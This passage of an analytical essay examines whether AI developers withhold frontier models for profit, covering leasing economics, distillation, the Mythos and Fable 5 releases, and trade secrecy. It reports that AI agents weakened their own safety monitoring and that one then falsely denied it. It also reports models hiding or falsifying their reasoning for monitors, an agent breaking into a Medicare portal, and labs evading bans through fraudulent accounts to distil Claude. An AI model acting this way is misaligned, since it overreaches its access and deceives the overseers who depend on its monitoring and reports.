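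Price competition can also lead a developer to lease less and use more of its chips for its own research, even if it has no fear of leakage. One of the researchers in the study by Field and colleagues suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. That is a return of ten times the cost, the same as leasing a model at $50 an hour when it costs $5 to run. If rivals drive the price down to $8, leasing returns only 1.6 times the cost, and research looks like a much better use of the chips. The estimate is one person's guess and presumably applies to the best uses, so we can't use it to work out how many chips a developer would move.

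### Distillation

The form of leakage that developers complain about most is distillation, in which a rival uses a stronger model's outputs to train its own. The rival can train on the stronger model's answers, and on its step-by-step reasoning if it can get the model to write that out. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers, then use the grades as the reward in further training. All of these methods require access to the stronger model's outputs, so nobody outside the company can distil a model that the developer keeps entirely in-house.

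On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, and it said the laboratories had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction and exchange more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude.

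| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and coordinating the use of tools |

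The laboratories got much of their access through companies that resell Claude. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with ordinary customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through IP addresses and other data attached to the requests, and that some of this data matched the public profiles of laboratory staff.

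When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer's lead over such a rival therefore begins to shrink on the day it releases a model. The three laboratories also used little access by commercial standards. Even at a dollar per exchange, they would have paid about $16 million, roughly a thousandth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of that year. Halving the amount of access a developer leases would therefore not halve what rivals learn, because they could still collect all the answers they wanted through the remaining half. To stop them, the developer has to keep rivals out or withhold the model from everyone.

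To keep rivals out, Anthropic built systems to detect suspicious patterns of requests, tightened its checks on the types of account that fraudsters used most, shared what it knew with other developers, and began work on making its models' answers less useful for training. These measures cost far less than withdrawing a product. Withholding is the better choice only if, despite them, the losses from leakage exceed the profit from leasing.

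Anthropic's complaint doesn't establish whether distillation makes leasing a system less profitable than keeping it in-house. The company counted exchanges but didn't estimate how much the rival models had improved or what that cost it in sales. It also had an interest in presenting the problem as serious, since it competes with the laboratories it accused and used the same post to argue for American limits on chip exports. It acknowledged that distillation is common and legitimate, and that developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation within a long-running dispute about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

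Distillation also increases competition for chips, according to Stratechery, because a customer who switches to a copied model needs chips that the original developer could have rented. Preventing copying therefore protects the developer's prices and reduces competition for hardware. Stratechery gives scarce chips and distillation as commercial reasons for Anthropic's decision not to offer its Mythos model widely that spring, alongside the security reasons that Anthropic gave.

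### Rivals and the size of the lead

At the end of July 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz argued in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* that a developer's best choice depends on how many rivals it has and how far ahead it is. In his view, one or two developers with a long lead should lease their models at a high markup, while developers level with several others should make their money from products built on their models. A developer with a narrow lead, which is where he placed OpenAI and Anthropic, might do best to keep its newest model to itself and use it to build products that competitors can't match with older technology.

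The condition for withholding helps explain why the middle case is different. A developer with a long lead would give up a very large leasing profit by withholding. In the earlier illustration, the only seller of a model made $394 billion a year, so withholding would pay better only if losses from leakage exceeded that. Developers level with their rivals make much less from leasing, but they have almost nothing to leak, because rivals learn little from a model no better than their own.

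With a narrow lead, the leasing profit is modest and rivals still have something to learn. Suppose the lead is just large enough for the developer to charge $10 an hour for its new model, while its previous model, which matches its rivals' best, leases for $8. Leasing the new model would earn about $44 billion a year and leasing the old one about $26 billion. Withholding the new model would therefore cost about $18 billion a year, and a developer might plausibly expect to lose more than that from leakage or competition with its own products if it leased the model.

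Kantrowitz doesn't address how little time a narrow lead gives the developer. If rivals are six months behind, the developer has about six months to build new products and win customers before others can build the same things. That may be long enough for software, but it is far too short for most other industries. Meanwhile, customers who have lost access to the developer's best model will be looking for another supplier.

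Stix and colleagues appear to disagree with Kantrowitz about companies with a long lead. They expect the companies furthest ahead to have the most reason to keep their systems in-house, whereas he expects them to lease. Who is right depends on what rivals can do with access to the model. If they can use it to speed up their own research, leasing puts the leader's whole future advantage at risk, and Stix and colleagues are probably right. If the model is mainly useful for work outside AI research, leasing it to banks and hospitals does little to help a rival, and the leader has no reason to turn the money down.

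Kantrowitz's description of the market in 2026 looks accurate. He expected five to seven leading developers instead of one or two, including Chinese companies that publish their weights and American ones, such as Google and Meta, that can afford to make little profit on AI. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which also covers Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that July, finds that the best open models remain close to the best closed ones and match them on several economically valuable tasks at much lower prices. But Kimi K3 had no clear cost advantage over its competitors because it was slower and used more computation per task.

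### Why developers go on leasing

In-house research may be worth more than leasing in the long run, but developers need cash for chips before that research pays off. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* covers commitments worth more than seven times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. A startup founder in the study by Field and colleagues thought that people overrate the chance of secret in-house models. The founder said developers have to raise another $20 billion every year, and to do that they need to show investors growing revenue. Financial pressure of this kind came up in 10 of the 25 interviews, almost as often as competitive advantage came up as a reason to keep models in-house.

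The need for investors also makes it harder for a developer to conceal how advanced its systems are, which Stix and colleagues suggest it might do to avoid spurring on its rivals. A developer that gives up leasing income has to raise money some other way, most obviously by telling investors about the remarkable model it is keeping in-house. Even if it shows them the model in confidence, such news tends to get out. Unless the developer already has plenty of money, in-house use is therefore more likely to lead to models that the public knows about but can't use than to secret ones.

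Customers often have complementary assets that a developer lacks. The economist David Teece used this term for whatever an innovator needs besides the invention itself to profit from it, such as factories, a sales force or expertise in a particular trade. He argued that if an invention is easy to imitate, the owners of these assets tend to end up with the profits. A model might design a promising drug, for instance, but somebody still has to run the clinical trials, obtain approval and persuade doctors to prescribe it.

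Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to a drug company that can do all this, and $4 billion to a developer that would have to build a drug company first. Both are better off if the developer leases the model at any price between the two. Similarly, the owners of shopping centres could run every shop themselves, but they usually collect rent from companies that know how to sell clothes or coffee. A researcher at a frontier developer told Field and colleagues that there were "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, because developers have far less expertise in every field except AI.

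This reply is weaker for trading and software. Trading firms need relatively little besides good predictions and capital, and AI developers already employ many programmers, so they have most of what they need to sell software. Stratechery expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to compete more directly with software companies. According to a summary by Invest Like the Best (2026), Rao has said that Anthropic's own products are meant to show customers what its models can do, and that the company doesn't aim to compete with those customers. Neither approach has so far required keeping models in-house, since Anthropic sells its programming tool, Claude Code, and also leases the models that run it to companies with competing tools.

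A developer that sells products and also leases its models can disadvantage competing firms without withholding its models entirely. It can charge them higher prices, give them slower service or delay their access to new models. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) presents a formal economic model in which this can be profitable, much as the owner of an operating system can disadvantage companies that write programs for it. But the economic model assumes a single dominant supplier, and in April 2026 businesses could choose between three large ones. A software company that gets poor terms from one supplier can turn to another, so the tactic would work mainly for a developer whose model was clearly the best.

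Leasing also helps a developer learn how well its model works. Rao said in the same interview that many of the standard tests no longer distinguish between good models, and that Anthropic relies instead on what customers tell it. A developer that used its best model only in-house would learn mostly how well the model does AI research, and might miss faults that show up in legal or medical work.

The main drawback of withholding a system is that rivals would take the developer's customers. Kantrowitz himself thought that withholding would "likely demolish" a developer's income from metered access. The loss could last well beyond the period of withholding. Anthropic's established business customers have been increasing their spending so quickly that losing one for a year could cost the company much more than that year's profit from the customer. Withholding also achieves less when a rival sells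 something similar, since anyone who wants a research assistant or answers to train on can get them from the rival.

Altman has rejected hoarding AI. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview on Invest Like the Best that Kantrowitz quotes, and he called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that he repeated the warning in August. These statements are some evidence of what OpenAI intends, and breaking such a public promise would be embarrassing. But they were easy to make while OpenAI depended on selling as widely as possible, and they leave open how long the company might use a model itself before others get it. A stronger test would be whether OpenAI, if it built the automated researcher it is aiming for, would lease it to Anthropic and Google.

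### Signs that withholding is becoming more profitable

A long gap between finishing a model and leasing it does not by itself reveal a commercial motive. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at both companies had safety reasons for not wanting some models released, and those would cause the same delay. Several other developments would make withholding more profitable, and outsiders could observe most of them at least roughly:

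- Models do more of the work of AI research. If a developer's progress speeds up faster than its spending on staff and chips, its in-house models are probably worth more, and so is keeping them from rivals.
- The developer moves chips from customers to its own research even though customers would pay more for them. It might limit usage or turn business away while its research budget grows.
- Older models keep selling. A developer gives up little by withholding its newest model if customers are content with the previous one and no rival offers anything better.
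- Rivals stay a few months behind and keep finding ways around the controls on distillation. If a developer's lead shrinks quickly after each release but holds while a model is in-house, leasing is probably what helps its rivals catch up.
- Money comes from somewhere other than leasing. Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of advertising, and a government contract or a large sale of shares could give other developers similar freedom for a time.
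- The developer's own products bring in more than metered access. It can then close that access without losing most of its income, and its former customers become competitors whom it would rather not supply.

By late 2026, scarce chips and falling leasing prices both encouraged developers to use their systems in-house. Anthropic's share offering had also made it less dependent on the next quarter's sales. But its new shareholders had bought in expecting rapid revenue growth, and most of its revenue still came from leasing its newest models.

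## What have AI developers kept back, and was money the reason?

Frontier developers have held models back from the public for between a few weeks and more than two years. One possible reason is commercial advantage, since rivals can't copy a model they can't access. But a developer may also fear misuse, lack the chips to serve the model, or need more time to test it. Outsiders can't easily tell these reasons apart on any single day, but over a few months they should lead to different behaviour. A developer protecting its lead would keep competitors out even after it had dealt with the dangers, and would have less reason to wait once a rival had something as good. One that feared misuse would restrict the dangerous abilities and release the rest when its safeguards were ready. A shortage of chips should lead to high prices and usage limits that ease as capacity grows. Testing should take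 about as long as it did for earlier models and end in an ordinary launch.

The table lists the main cases. It leaves out any model that a developer has concealed completely, so it probably makes developers look more open than they are.

| Model | Length of delay | Who could use it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About six months, to March 2023 | Staff, testers and Microsoft |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | More than two years, from late 2022 | A small group of partners |
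| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 15 weeks, from 24 February 2026 until a similar model went on general sale | Staff, and about 50 organisations from 7 April |
| The model behind OpenAI's mathematical results | At least seven weeks from 6 October 2026 | OpenAI's researchers |
| A research version of Claude (Anthropic) | At least 15 weeks from 10 August 2026, if it was one model throughout | Anthropic's researchers |

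### GPT-4 and Voice Engine

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model safer and more reliable. In the middle of that period it launched ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model. At GPT-4's release, paying subscribers could use it up to a message cap, and software developers had to join a waiting list. The delay and the limits are what we would expect if OpenAI first tested the model and then was short of chips. A company trying to keep its lead to itself is unlikely to have sold the model when no competitor had anything as good.

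However, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, ran GPT-4 in its Bing search engine for five weeks before the launch without telling the public which model it was. The model was in commercial use while its test results were still confidential.

OpenAI's Voice Engine imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company built it in late 2022 and announced it in March 2024, but offered it only to a few partners. It feared that people would use cloned voices to deceive others, particularly in an election year. A year later, it still had not made the system generally available.

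Protecting a commercial lead doesn't explain well why OpenAI held back its voice cloning system, because companies such as ElevenLabs were already selling the same kind of product. The system wasn't too expensive to serve either, since the same technology already produced the ready-made voices in ChatGPT. Two years is also a long time to test a product that competitors already sell. The remaining explanation is fear of misuse, which could have been partly financial. Voice cloning would have earned little compared with ChatGPT, and a wave of fraud using OpenAI's voices could have brought lawsuits and damaged the larger business. If money was the reason, OpenAI held the product back to avoid losses greater than the income it would bring in.

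### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had not done with any earlier model. On 7 April, it announced the model but said it would not release it for general use, largely because of the model's skill in cybersecurity. Without human help, Mythos could find flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers did not know about, and write programs to exploit them.

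A footnote in the same document says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to hold the model back. Anthropic may have done so because it thought the danger was real. But the footnote also means that no rule would have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model whenever it liked.

Anthropic gave access to organisations that could use the model to repair software. Its *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Google is one of Anthropic's main competitors in AI, so it would be an odd partner if Anthropic's chief concern were keeping the model away from rivals. But Google also supplies Anthropic with computing power, which may have made it hard to leave out.

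Nine days after the announcement, *The Economist* suggested in *Release tension* (2026) that a developer gains from such restrictions in three ways. They prevent distillation, save scarce chips, and weaken the makers of independent applications, such as the coding tool Cursor, who cannot build on the developer's best model and so lose ground to its own products.

The last of these gains doesn't fit Mythos well. Anthropic didn't offer Mythos to ordinary users of its own coding tool, Claude Code, either, so Cursor was at no new disadvantage. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues more generally that AI companies have to own the relationship with the user to avoid selling an interchangeable commodity. That would give Anthropic a reason to offer a better model in Claude Code than Cursor could get, but it didn't do that with Mythos.

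Chips were scarce. *Release tension* notes that Anthropic was already limiting how much customers could use Claude at busy times, and that Mythos cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, the best model then on general sale. But when Anthropic released a similar model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, it managed the shortage by charging for use. Businesses paid for what they used from the first day. Subscribers got the model at no extra charge for two weeks, after which they were to pay for each use until there was enough capacity. Anthropic could have rationed Mythos by price in the same way in April, so the shortage alone does not explain why most customers couldn't buy it.

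Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), compared with $125 for Mythos Preview. The 60 per cent fall in nine weeks may mean that Anthropic had found a cheaper way to run such models, or that the April price included a premium for exclusivity. The second explanation fits less well with the $100 million of free usage that Anthropic promised to Glasswing and other participants. At list prices, that was a little less than one day of the company's revenue in the second quarter, but it still took up chips that other customers would have paid for.

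The fear of misuse fits the sequence of events best. In April, Anthropic said it hoped to release models of this kind once it had strong enough safeguards, and in June it released Fable 5. Fable 5 passes requests about cybersecurity, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to an older and weaker model and notifies the user. This happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions. Approved security organisations could use Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards removed. The restriction had narrowed from the whole model to the abilities that Anthropic had called dangerous. Ordinary testing could also account for much of the delay, since the fifteen weeks from first internal use to general sale were fewer than OpenAI spent on GPT-4.

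Anthropic's chief executive has said that withholding Mythos hurt the company commercially. The loss is hard to check because customers kept buying the company's older models, so Anthropic gave up only the extra income that Mythos would have brought in.

By this time the government was also involved. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes an executive order of 2 June that set up federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, expects government involvement, scarce chips and security worries to reinforce one another and keep restricting access. *Model access for third parties* (2026) reports that by late June the most powerful internal models were not on sale to the public at any price, and predicts that government pressure will make releases harder still. A developer under such pressure may withhold a model it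 would like to sell. The order came too late to explain the April decision, but it could explain some of the later delays.

### A restriction aimed at competitors

Anthropic's commercial interests are easier to see in the restrictions it placed on Fable 5 than in the delay before its release. One safeguard detects distillation attempts and passes those requests to the weaker model. Anthropic says it does this because companies in authoritarian countries could otherwise gain similar abilities and release them without protections. That may be true, but blocking distillation would be just as useful to a company that cared only about its sales.

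*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic at first secretly weakened Fable 5's answers for users it detected doing research on language models. After complaints, Anthropic began telling these users, but it still refused to let AI researchers use the model's full abilities for that work. Anthropic argued that it was unsafe for others to make advances in language models. The article rejects this as an excuse and compares the restriction to Google barring people from using its search engine to work on rival search engines.

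This case comes closest to what the theory of leakage predicts. The customers could pay, the chips were available, and Anthropic restricted the kind of work that helps a rival most. A developer could have honest safety reasons for wanting everyone to do AI research more slowly, but it would then have the same reason to limit its own research. Anthropic's staff were using its models heavily for research that spring. When the company later delayed one of its own training runs, it gave something up too, which makes the safety argument more believable for November than for June.

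The hidden version of the restriction is harder to defend than the open one. Users who know that a model won't do a task can find another supplier, but they may waste weeks on weakened answers if they aren't told. Telling them would have protected the public from dangerous research just as well, but it would also have made the restriction easier to get around. A developer could want to prevent that for the sake of either safety or profit.

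### The models behind the mathematics

In the second half of 2026, both companies showed the public what their unreleased models could do. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described work by an unreleased research version of Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that certain points, the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and an unreleased version of Claude proved the full hypothesis. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

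In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about fluid flow, and on 6 October it published hundreds of further results from an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is "working to responsibly release the model". The paper gives no release date and does not say which risks the company still has to deal with.

The cost of serving the model seems a poor explanation here. According to OpenAI, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which it already sells to individuals. That average may leave out failed attempts, and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it could still run short of chips if many of them asked for three hours at a time. But it could deal with that by charging more, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

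By late November, OpenAI's model had been in use for less time than GPT-4 was before its release, so ordinary testing could still explain the delay. The results are weak evidence about commercial motives, because a developer gives up almost no revenue by publishing a proof and gains excellent publicity. If the same model was also speeding up OpenAI's AI research, that work would be worth far more, and the company would have a strong reason to leave it out of the announcement.

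Knowing how developers treat outsiders who don't threaten their business would help explain why they withhold models. A university group studying a model's safety, for example, needs few chips and sells no competing product. A developer that withholds a model because the public might misuse it can still give such a group access under strict conditions. If it refuses the group too, it more likely fears theft or wants to keep the model's abilities private. *Model access for third parties* reports that in June almost none of the outside organisations it considered had access to the strongest internal models.

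### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale. According to the report, many employees no longer believed that such models could be released safely. Some had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Researchers had also seen models hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to stop offering future frontier models to the public and use them only internally, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

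Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety by releasing the models. These employees have seen the models and know something of how their employers make decisions. On their account, money pushes a developer to sell its best system and worries about safety hold it back, which is the reverse of the claim that profits push developers to keep powerful systems secret. The sources were anonymous and probably more worried than the average employee, since people who are content with their employer's plans have less reason to call a journalist. But if complaints about withholding models for profit had been common, a sample that leans towards critics of the companies would probably have included some.

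An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow model releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It cited a delay in training a recent model while it improved security. In their replies, neither company ruled out keeping future models in-house.

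Anthropic's point about internal use is important. Mills writes that unreleased models were behind some of the year's most serious incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A company that withholds a model because it might escape control, but lets thousands of copies work on its own research, still runs much of the risk and keeps all the benefit for itself. Its limits on its own staff's use of the model are therefore better evidence of its motives than its limits on customers.

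Some of the people Mills spoke to would like frontier models to stay inside the leading companies, which would sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. In July, Big Technology had described a very similar strategy as the most profitable one for a developer with a narrow lead. A board could adopt this strategy for safety or for profit, and it would look the same to outsiders. Minutes of the decision or a forecast of the revenue the company expected to lose would help them tell which. A developer could also say in advance which safety results would lead it to release the model, and then keep to that.

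### Is "too dangerous to release" a sales pitch?

Many critics suspect that developers exaggerate the danger of their models to make them sound impressive. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* calls such warnings "great marketing for these vendors". Altman made the same accusation against Anthropic. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* quotes him comparing the company to someone who announces that he is about to drop a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. The figure looks like a dig at Glasswing, although Anthropic was giving away $100 million of usage.

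The publicity brought in customers, or at least enquiries. *Release tension* describes an Asian bank whose board summoned its chief executive to ask how the bank could get into Glasswing as quickly as JPMorgan had. Such demand is valuable to a company that plans to sell a similar model to everyone two months later.

Critics accused AI developers of withholding models as a form of marketing even before the developers had large revenues. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking attention. It released the full model that November, after finding little evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, but it needed money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it between the announcement and the full release.

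A warning can be good advertising and also be true. Outsiders could check part of the claim about Mythos, because software makers received reports of flaws in their own products and could see whether these were real. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already published flaw in the core of Windows. Security specialists with nothing to gain from Anthropic's sales mostly took the danger seriously. Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) supports the restriction. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* calls the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness", but objects that one private company made the decision alone and that fifty chosen organisations can't replace the expertise of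 the whole research community.

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered a version of its GPT-5.4 model with stronger hacking abilities to vetted users only. It later made a limited release under a programme called Daybreak, which Leicht takes as a sign that Anthropic's caution was more than marketing. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI would have copied Anthropic whether it had found the same dangers or only noticed how well banks received the announcement.

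Frightening people can also cost a company money. DeepLearning.AI's article argues that a company that describes its product as a weapon makes governments more likely to treat it as one, and the American government later restricted exports of Fable 5. Anthropic might not have foreseen this, but a company interested only in sales would have had reason to describe its next product in less alarming terms.

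The marketing charge is also hard to reconcile with the charge of secrecy. A developer that announces a model and publishes a report of more than 240 pages on it is publicizing the model, even if it declines to sell it. Rivals learn what has become possible, regulators learn whom to ask about it, and the public can argue over the decision. Mythos was secret for the six weeks between 24 February and 7 April, and after that it was publicly known but unavailable. Critics can reasonably say that Anthropic hid the model at first and advertised it afterwards, but any argument based on Mythos that profit encourages secrecy has to rest on those six weeks.

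### Incidents

Developers have less to gain commercially from publishing their failures than from publishing their mathematics. Even so, by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of the cases dated from May or June.

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

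How badly this reflects on OpenAI depends on when it learned of the break-in. Agents take so many actions that a developer may discover a break-in only when it searches old records. If OpenAI found this one in September, its monitoring failed, but if it knew in June, it left a government unaware of the break-in for about three months.

Security researchers often wait about 90 days before publishing a flaw, to give its owner time to repair it. That custom could justify a delay in telling the public, but not in telling the victim, who has to know about the flaw to repair it. Investigation and legal advice also take time, but a first warning can be a single sentence. A company that knew and still waited would most plausibly have been worried about its reputation or liability, which are both financial concerns.

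OpenAI disclosed other problems more quickly. On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company had no satisfying explanation. A firm set on hiding its failures would not have disclosed such embarrassing cases.

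We can't tell from 19 published cases how many incidents there were. A developer that publishes none may have had just as many, but customers who judge by the public record will prefer it because it looks safer. Each company therefore has a financial reason to disclose less than its competitors, unless all of them have to report by the same rules.

### Methods and published transparency

Secrecy about methods is much easier to trace to competition, because developers have given it as a reason. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety.

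Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score the largest developers each year on what they make public. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Xiong, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people used their models after release.

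Part of that fall may come from changes in the index. The 2025 edition added questions on how companies acquire data, how customers use the models and how companies monitor them. It also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and newcomers with low scores would pull down the average. Meta, which was in both editions, fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. A drop of that size probably reflects more than new questions, but we can't say how much more without both years' answers to the same questions.

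The pattern of scores is hard to explain by the profit motive alone. All these companies want to make money, yet some publish far more than others. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company values it, rather than on incentives shared across the industry. Profit may still explain why the average is low. Training data is the clearest example, since a company that lists the books and websites it used helps its rivals and invites copyright claims.

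Developers can also be selective about what they publish. OpenAI released its mathematical results with computer-checkable proofs, statistics on the problems attempted, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Full records of the reasoning would have been more useful to mathematicians who want to know how the model works, but also to a rival that wanted to train its own model on them.

Safety research should be the easiest kind for AI developers to share, because a disaster caused by one company's model would hurt the whole industry. But much of this research is also commercially useful, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product. The research can also make a developer's own models look bad. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers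 about generative AI. Former staff told the newspaper that the laboratory was reluctant to publish results that helped competitors or made its own Gemini models look bad. If they were right, the commercial motive is fairly clear. A company can also publish a great deal about how safe a model is while revealing little about how to build one. Anthropic's long report on Mythos, for example, describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of public, private and machine-generated material.

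### Reasons to disclose

Customers can force a company to be more open, as they did when they complained about Fable 5's hidden restriction. Businesses that build on a model need to know when it will refuse a task or pass it to a weaker model, and they may leave a supplier that doesn't tell them. Customers have less influence over a model they have never been able to buy.

Secrecy makes it harder to hire researchers, as Bostrom noted, and it tends to break down when staff disagree with it. More than two dozen people talked to Axios about models that their companies had not released, and a developer planning to conceal a dangerous system for years would risk similar disclosures.

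Investors want good news, and a developer that loses billions of dollars a quarter has to give them some, but they can also insist on bad news. Anthropic's computing costs, and its income from customers who broke its rules, became public in detail because the company was selling shares and American law punishes misleading statements to buyers. That pressure applies to anything that might affect the value of the shares, so it would be more likely to force disclosure of a costly accident than of a dangerous ability that has not yet caused any losses.

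The same law can delay an announcement, because American rules limit what a company may say in public while it is offering shares. Alpöge has said he found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis late on a Sunday night, four days before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), he messaged Amodei to ask about "my ability to announce", and made the proof public on Friday, the day after the shares' debut. The news would, if anything, have raised the price buyers would pay for the shares, so Anthropic had no obvious financial reason to withhold it for five days, and legal caution is the more likely explanation.

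## How have owners of other valuable techniques used secrecy and leasing?

Frontier AI developers have a short record, and it is hard to separate the effects of money, scarce chips and fear of misuse on their decisions. Owners of older techniques also had to choose whether to hide them, lease them or sell them outright, and we know how their choices turned out.

### Why knowledge is hard to sell

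Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) describes a problem with selling ideas. Buyers can't tell what an idea is worth until they have heard it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Suppose a chemist has found a way to make a dye at half the usual cost. A dye company won't pay much for a vague promise, so it asks how the method works. If the chemist explains, the company can use the method without paying.

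Even a buyer who pays for the information can copy it for almost nothing and pass it on. Arrow concluded that, without legal protection, the owner can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information and selling it to nobody. He thought this was wasteful for society and often disappointing for the owner, since others may be better able to exploit the information. It also doesn't keep the information secret forever, because using it in production reveals at least part of it and staff take what they know to their next employer.

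Leasing solves much of this problem for an AI developer. Customers can spend a few dollars on a model, judge the answers and decide whether to buy more without seeing the weights. Leasing doesn't work for training methods, because a developer would have to explain its method to a rival before the rival would buy it. On Arrow's reasoning, we should expect developers to lease out their models and hide their methods, which most of them do. But a model's answers are also information, and rivals can train their own models on them.

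### Patents and trade secrets

A patent is the usual legal protection against copying. The inventor publishes a description clear enough for a specialist to follow, and in return the state bars others from using the invention for a limited time, now generally 20 years from the application. A trade secret can last much longer, but the law protects it only against theft and broken promises of confidentiality. A rival that makes the same discovery independently, or buys the product and takes it apart, may use what it learns.

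American manufacturers in the 1990s relied more on secrecy than on patents. For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) surveyed managers of industrial research laboratories in 1994. They approached 3,240 laboratories, received 1,478 replies and excluded the smallest firms from their analysis. For each method, such as secrecy or patenting, managers estimated the share of their firm's recent innovations for which it had effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage. Firms often combine methods, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

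| Method of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Being first to market | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Manufacturing strength | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Patents protect processes, or ways of making things, less well than they protect products. A rival can buy a product and study it, but a process stays inside the factory, where its owner can keep it secret. A rival that copies a patented process can hide the copying in the same way. Training a model is a process, so a developer that patented a training method would reveal it to rivals and would struggle to prove that they had used it.

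Cohen and colleagues also asked managers about the last invention their laboratory had decided not to patent. Sixty-five per cent said rivals could easily have invented around the patent, and 47 per cent objected to how much an application discloses. Disclosure was the main reason for 24 per cent. Secrecy had also become more important, though the team could not explain why. Of the 33 industries they could compare with a 1983 survey, none had secrecy among its two most effective ways of protecting a new product in 1983, but 24 did by 1994.

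The survey counted innovations without weighing their value. If patents protected only a tenth of a firm's inventions, but that tenth brought in most of its profit, patents would still get a low score. The survey also covered only manufacturing. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Innovation and Appropriability*, used US Census surveys from 2008 to 2015 that reached more than 40,000 firms a year across the economy. They found that firms still rated trade secrets above patents. About two-thirds of the surveyed firms said ordinary patents were not important to them.

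Secrecy about training methods is therefore normal business practice, and a developer can adopt it without being unusually greedy or having unusual technology. The surveys are not evidence of how often firms hide finished products, because manufacturers seldom have a reason to hide them.

### Why makers of durable machines leased them

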